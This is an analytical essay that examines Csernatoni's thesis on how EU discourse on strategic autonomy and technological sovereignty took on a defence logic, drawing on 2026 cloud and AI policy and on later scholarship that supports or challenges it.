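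In 2021 the Commission presented the AI Act as a way to protect digital sovereignty. But in the memorandum to its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), it wrote that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". Yet its strategy paper of the same day named a human-centred approach, with safety, human oversight and respect for fundamental rights, as one of the levers of technological sovereignty. Officials apparently hadn't settled whether rules on rights count as part of sovereignty. This supports Csernatoni's point that the meaning of the word keeps shifting, but gives less support to the idea that its various uses form a coherent whole.

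The cloud proposal is the clearest case so far of sovereignty as a legal requirement in a civilian field. Three companies from outside the EU hold over 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The Commission worries that foreign laws could force these companies to hand over European data, or that a foreign government could interrupt the service. It therefore proposes four levels of assurance, with criteria such as supply chain control, the location of equipment and staff, and cybersecurity. Providers would assess themselves for level 1, and outside auditors would check levels 2 to 4. Almost every public body would have to buy at least level 1, and member states would assess which public activities need a higher level. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) lists energy, healthcare and water supplies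 among the sectors concerned, as well as law enforcement and defence.

Foreign control, which decided who could receive EDF money in 2021, would now help decide who can sell cloud services to some public bodies. Unlike the EDF rule, the proposal would still let a service under foreign control qualify for level 3 if the Commission recognises its home country as trustworthy. Worries about foreign access to European data go back at least to the Snowden disclosures and would explain most of the proposal on their own, so the rule may not have come from defence.

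The Commission still makes its legal case in terms of low politics. It bases the proposal on treaty articles about the single market and industrial competitiveness, and it justifies the higher assurance levels on grounds of "public order" rather than national security, which the treaties leave to the member states. The proposal would give it new tasks, such as choosing priority projects in advanced AI and buying cloud services on behalf of national authorities. It asked for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff for these tasks, 15 of them from its existing workforce, a modest expansion for a body said to benefit from the language of survival.

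Funding is the weak point, as it was in 2021. The Commission estimates that Europe needs an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, about €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and another €100 billion for cloud and AI. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that these are mostly targets for mobilising investment. Much of the money would have to come from private investors, who will want a return whatever the project's purpose.

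The EU's next long-term budget could change more than the package does. For 2028–2034 the Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund of €410 billion, with €125 billion for defence and space. Taylor says it would bring together the existing defence programmes, civilian research and support for strategic industries. In late 2025 Parliament and the member states agreed to open some existing research programmes to defence and dual-use work, and Taylor also wants the EU to remove the civilian-only clause from Horizon Europe. If it does, the separation between civilian and defence research that survived the 2021 Action Plan will largely disappear, and Csernatoni's argument will look much stronger. But the fund is named for competitiveness rather than sovereignty, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an obvious reason to spend more on defence. Governments must also agree on the long-term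 budget unanimously, and last time they cut the Commission's defence proposal by nearly two fifths.

### Two logics in 2026

Later that June, Csernatoni (2026) argued in *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech* that the EU is paying for drones, AI and other military technology without having decided what kind of war it is preparing for or what political limits it wants to keep. Several governments remain wary of defence projects led by the Commission and insist that decisions about military capabilities belong to them and to NATO.

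She also writes that Brussels "regulates civilian AI under one logic and industrializes defense under another". This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the 2022 article. If the logic of defence had moved into technology policy, the two fields should by now share one logic, or at least overlap a good deal. The Commission's own papers support her later view, because its vocabulary has changed more than its policy. It wrote that civilian breakthroughs in AI, chips and similar fields "flow directly into the security domain", but it left critical technologies for defence and space out of the June package because they have their own frameworks for security of supply.

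Csernatoni sees the separation as partly a weakness. The AI models that automate office work can also help with intelligence analysis or targeting, and she wants the EU to get better at moving inventions between civilian and military use, which she calls "strategic conversion". She also wants limits, and warns against turning "every start-up, lab, and data space into a defense asset". Her 2022 article described the spread of a security purpose as already under way, but here she treats it as a danger the EU can still avoid.

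Csernatoni has also taken part in the process she studies. In a Carnegie paper on European AI policy, Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova recommended that the EU and its member states "consider AI a facet of European strategic autonomy". In 2026 she advised the EU to link defence readiness to digital sovereignty in its next security strategy. She also advised it to work out where it needs its own computing power and AI models for defence and where it can rely on trusted partners.

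## How have other scholars received and tested the argument?

Paperguide, a website that aggregates academic papers, lists 34 citations of Csernatoni's article but doesn't separate passing mentions from substantive use. *The Imaginaries of Autonomy and Sovereignty in Strategic Documents* (Molnár and Jakusné Harnos, 2024), a closely related study of how EU documents used "autonomy" and "sovereignty" between 1998 and 2024, cites the article. Direct criticism is scarce, and most of the evidence that bears on Csernatoni's thesis comes from research on other questions.

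The field is also small, so scholars may settle some of their disagreements before publishing. Csernatoni commented on drafts of two of the works discussed below, and she has written with Bruno Oliveira Martins, whose research offers one of the better challenges to her thesis.

### Which way did the language move?

Bellanova and colleagues, who edited the 2022 special issue, summarise the article in a way that nearly reverses its abstract. In their summary, digital rhetoric frames the defence industry, whereas in the abstract, defence logic enters technology policy. This is probably more than loose wording, because it matches their own history of the term "digital sovereignty", in which defence adopted the language late. They write that EU talk of digital sovereignty was still mostly about cybersecurity but had "started to emerge" in more traditional areas of security, and they cite Csernatoni's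 article as their example for defence.

Both descriptions can be true if they are about different things. The editors follow a phrase, which could have reached arms policy after it became common in digital policy. The abstract is about the reasoning that depending on outsiders threatens survival, which could have spread from arms policy to digital policy at the same time.

The two possibilities would leave different evidence, though. If defence officials borrowed the phrase, it should appear in documents about the arms industry after 2019, along with digital policy concerns such as data and cloud services. If digital officials borrowed the reasoning, they should have begun to judge civilian suppliers by nationality or military relevance, whether or not they used the word "sovereignty". The Commission's 2021 Action Plan on civil, defence and space industries contains some evidence of both,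 so it can't settle the question.

The editors also state the article's conclusion more firmly than Csernatoni does. She writes of a "potential impact" on European security integration, while they say the spread of the concept is "likely to have profound implications" for European integration as a whole.

Three other articles in the issue are useful to compare with Csernatoni's. In one, André Barrinha and George Christou study the EU's claim to sovereignty in cyberspace. According to the editors, they examine how the EU defines the claim, whether it is legitimate and how officials turn it into policy. The last question matters here because answering it requires evidence of what happened after the speeches.

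Monsees and Lambach come closer to Csernatoni's method, since they too study shared pictures of the world and its threats. But they trace the sense of danger to the rivalry between the United States and China rather than to European defence policy. They also think that true digital sovereignty is probably out of Europe's reach, but that the talk about it is worth studying for what it reveals about European politics.

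Andrea Calderaro and Stella Blumfelde write about AI and ask in their subtitle whether digital sovereignty is a "false promise". According to the editors, the two examine EU efforts to set standards for AI and quantum computing, and find that the EU is adopting protectionist strategies to keep its citizens' data safe. They are partly asking whether the EU can achieve digital sovereignty, while Csernatoni asks how the desire for it affects EU policy, so her argument could hold even if the EU can't achieve it.

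Perhaps the best support for Csernatoni in the issue comes from an article on cybersecurity by Benjamin Farrand and Helena Carrapico, one of the editors. They argue that the EU used to treat private technology companies as partners but now presents the non-European ones as a security threat. Security aims have thus come to shape how the EU governs a market, much as Csernatoni describes, but they came through cybersecurity rather than defence. Two further articles, on police databases and border controls, are about internal security. The EU has built shared databases for police and border guards for more than twenty years, so digital policy had a much closer source of security thinking than the military.

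According to the editors, all the contributors agree that digital sovereignty is more than an empty slogan. The editors allow that it might turn out to be "just another buzzword", but no article in the issue argues this.

### A place among studies of imaginaries

The fullest later discussion of Csernatoni's argument is in a 2026 survey by Biegon and colleagues. They sort studies of security imaginaries into four strands and put hers in the first, which treats security imaginaries as a type of sociotechnical imaginary. That strand also includes Benjamin Johnson's study of sensors in the Arctic, while Monsees and Lambach are in a different strand, on geopolitical order. Biegon and colleagues also cite Csernatoni for the idea that groups intervene to fix their preferred meaning until it seems natural.

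Biegon and colleagues mildly criticise Csernatoni by implication. They object that scholars have blurred the line between the two kinds of imaginary, although studies of security imaginaries also cover identity and political order. They don't name her in this objection, but she is one of their two examples of research that merges the two kinds.

Their other complaints are that scholars across the field took up the word "imaginary" faster than they worked out what it meant, and that some attach it to another concept without explaining what it adds. Csernatoni's abstract is open to this charge. It uses "discourses", "logic", "rhetoric", "floating signifiers" and "security imaginary" within a couple of hundred words, and one could restate most of the argument without "security imaginary". The term seems to add a picture of a future Europe that makes the separate policies look like parts of one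 project.

Biegon and colleagues also fault the field for paying little attention to method. Most of its evidence comes from official texts. They repeat a recommendation by Maria Mälksoo, who studied Poland and the Baltic states, that work on elites should ideally also look at the security practices of ordinary people. Some researchers have used interviews or spent time with soldiers. Berenike Prem looks at how designers test autonomous weapons and encode which targets the weapons may attack.

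Csernatoni's reliance on elite texts matters most because the word "hegemonic" implies that potential critics have been persuaded. The Commission's speeches are evidence of what it wanted others to accept. Evidence of whether they did accept it would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from the finance ministries that pay for these policies or from engineers who have to decide whether a civilian project should have a military use.

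The usual reply is that this research examines how a policy became possible. Biegon and colleagues add that imaginaries depend so much on context that testing for general causal laws makes little sense. But a researcher could still ask finance ministry officials whether they came to take the language of sovereignty for granted, since that is a question about what particular people believed and doesn't require a general law.

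### Did it start somewhere else?

One challenge to Csernatoni's argument is that digital sovereignty began outside defence, in French and German worries about data and American platforms. This objection is an inference from the work of Bellanova and colleagues, who describe the history but don't use it to challenge Csernatoni.

They also list five concerns behind the EU's later use of the term. The EU depends on foreign digital services, has too little control over them and over its citizens' data, and is losing competitiveness. It therefore finds it harder to build technology that embodies its values, and it is vulnerable to cyber threats. Only the last concern is plainly about security, and by it the editors mean ransomware, data breaches and disinformation rather than armed attack. They find that before 2019 security appeared mainly as a condition for protecting the digital economy and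 European values.

But this need not refute Csernatoni's argument, because a word with a civilian past can still acquire a security purpose later. The EU's cybersecurity strategies even seem to follow the order in her title, from strategic autonomy to technological sovereignty. The 2013 strategy mentioned neither digital nor technological sovereignty. The 2017 revision called for "strategic autonomy", and technological sovereignty first appeared in the strategy of December 2020. Cybersecurity was always a matter of security, though, so this sequence is a poor test of whether the logic of defence reached ordinary economic policy.

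Mawdsley and Martins posed a harder challenge in 2021 by tracing the vision behind the European Defence Fund back to the late 1960s. They compared decades of European initiatives with the elements of Jasanoff's definition of a sociotechnical imaginary. Europeans feared a technology gap with the United States and believed that spending on defence technology would drive civilian innovation and so economic growth. People in the EU institutions, above all in the Commission, promoted this vision for decades. It became stable in the early 2000s and then received a budget through the fund.

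Mawdsley and Martins offer this as an alternative to explanations that treat the fund as a response to a more dangerous world, or as the work of an ambitious Commission or of arms lobbyists. Their study came out before Csernatoni's article, but it raises a problem for her argument. If officials had thought of defence, technology and growth together since the 1970s, there was no separate field of technology policy for a defence logic to enter, and the new terms of 2016 to 2020 would only have renamed an existing programme.

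Their own account contains a partial answer. They call the belief that defence research drives civilian innovation "in many ways, a story of the past", and by 2021 the Commission itself saw start-ups and other civilian firms increasingly leading innovation in defence. The old belief gave the Commission a reason to fund arms research, but much less reason to treat a civilian cloud service or an AI start-up as a strategic asset. Csernatoni's article is about how treating them that way came to seem reasonable, so the longer history weakens her account of the defence industry more than her account of digital policy.

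### One vision or several?

Csernatoni expected the overlapping uses of sovereignty to produce "a more unified security imaginary". Mawdsley and Martins (2025), in *War economy vs European Silicon Valley?*, found two competing visions of European defence after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In one, Europe rearms through mass industrial production, as in a war economy, while in the other it relies on new and disruptive technologies, many of which also have civilian uses. The visions differ on time, financing and what the authors call ontology, roughly what kind of thing European defence is.

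Mawdsley and Martins say that the visions are not mutually exclusive but lead to different policies. To use an example that is not theirs, a government with a billion euros to spend could order artillery shells from an established manufacturer or invest in twenty drone and AI companies, most of which may fail. Supporters of either plan can say that they are defending European sovereignty, so the word will not help the government choose.

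They present this as a contribution to research on imaginaries in times of crisis, so using it against Csernatoni is again an inference. She could reply that both camps assume Europe should be able to arm itself, and that this is the unity she meant. That would be a rather limited unity, because it leaves open nearly everything governments argue about. The war also began after most of the events she was writing about, so an imaginary that was becoming more unified in 2021 could have split in 2022.

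Studies of digital policy raise a similar doubt. In *The EU digital strategy between sovereignty and green transformation*, Reiners and Kachelmann (2025) read EU strategies, laws and summit conclusions from 2015 to early 2025 and found four main narratives: digital sovereignty, the joint digital and green transition, fundamental rights, and growth and competitiveness. If sovereignty had become common sense, one might expect the other three to have faded, or officials to have restated them in its terms. But the presence of all four doesn't show which takes priority when they conflict, since an official may mention the climate in every strategy and still choose a European supplier over a greener one.

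Lucenti, Bonnamy and colleagues (2026) address this more directly in *‘Having Your (Digital) Cake and Eating It’* by following two narratives over time. They collected 64 speeches, strategies and agreements, mainly from von der Leyen's first term, and compared how EU leaders spoke of digital sovereignty and of "connectivity", meaning closer links with other countries and open markets. In 2015 the Commission praised digitalisation for "sweeping aside barriers of geography and distance". By the mid-2020s it still wanted such links but chose them with more autonomy in mind, and the two narratives had converged.

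Lucenti and colleagues see this as the EU managing to reconcile openness with autonomy. It can also support Csernatoni's argument, since openness survived only after officials had adapted it to the aims of sovereignty, which is how a hegemonic idea is supposed to absorb its rivals. However, Lucenti and colleagues selected texts that mentioned connectivity, digital sovereignty or both, so their study can't show how much digital policy was made without reference to either.

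Broeders, Cristiano and Kaminska (2023), in *In Search of Digital Sovereignty and Strategic Autonomy*, come closest to testing the argument independently, because they look at policies as well as words. They argue that geopolitical aims have been entering EU digital policy in three ways. The Commission uses ordinary market powers for strategic ends, as when it picks American technology companies for competition cases. It asks for foreign policy concerns to be respected in national markets, as with the rules on 5G suppliers. It also writes "hybrid" laws that combine market aims, fundamental rights and geopolitics, and they count the AI Act among these.

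The general trend matches Csernatoni's account, but some of the evidence is debatable. Broeders and colleagues concede that, apart from choosing its cases, the Commission has little room to bend competition law because the procedures are well established. They also read the AI Act as partly a signal to foreign technology companies and their governments, and mention that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, rebuked the EU for not trying to be an "innovation partner" to the United States. His complaint shows that the law annoyed an influential American, but it is much weaker evidence that the EU intended the law as a signal.

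Broeders and colleagues disagree with Csernatoni's abstract about where this leads. They think the EU has most influence when it acts through the single market, where it has real powers, and least when it acts through foreign policy, where each government guards its own position. Putting geopolitics first could therefore produce "strategic cacophony", with governments adopting different policies, as they had already begun to do over Chinese equipment in 5G networks. It could also damage the EU's reputation as a defender of open markets and rights. Broeders and colleagues thank Csernatoni for comments and cite her essay on the Chips Act, but they don't discuss the article. The contrast between her unified imaginary and their cacophony is an inference too, and it may be smaller than it looks, since governments can share an idea of Europe and still disagree about whether to allow Huawei equipment.

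### Critic and adviser

Csernatoni also advises the institutions whose language she analyses. According to her CV, she and Martins wrote a chapter in 2024 on "keeping the technological edge" in security and defence for a European Parliament briefing whose title begins with "Sovereign". In 2025 she co-wrote a paper for the EU's delegation in Canada on cooperation between the EU and Canadian defence industries. She works on two EU-funded projects, one on cyber diplomacy and one on digital partnerships in the Indo-Pacific.

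This is a problem by her own theory. If a security purpose comes to seem natural because people in many fields keep repeating it, then an expert who repeats it in a policy paper helps make it seem natural. The clearest example is Csernatoni's 2021 Carnegie paper, which has a section headed "Strategic Autonomy Isn't Just Defense, It's Also Technology". There she herself extends the term to technology, a step that her article a year later treats as something to explain. The paper then asks how Europe can increase its technological capacity, which takes for granted that it should.

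In her defence, explaining how a belief spread does not show that the belief is false. Europe does depend on foreign companies for much of its technology. Someone who thinks this is dangerous, but also that the language of survival makes bad spending harder to question, has good reason to talk to officials. Biegon and colleagues want researchers who study imaginaries to do so more often, and to make their findings useful to wider audiences.

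Lucenti and colleagues also combine the two roles. They treat strategic narratives as tools of persuasion that may serve particular interests, and then recommend that the EU's digital cooperation with other countries "increasingly incorporate security logics".

The defence justifies the goal of sovereignty better than the vocabulary. Csernatoni can want Europe to depend less on others without contradicting herself. But she has also warned that "strategic autonomy" can hide trade-offs and that people should ask who benefits from it, so her advice should name the costs and beneficiaries whenever it uses the term. Her 2026 paper, which warns against turning every laboratory into a defence asset, does more of this than the 2021 heading did. Readers have reason to watch for deference because of the EU funding, but her 2021 criticism of weak democratic control over the Commission's defence role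 was not deferential.
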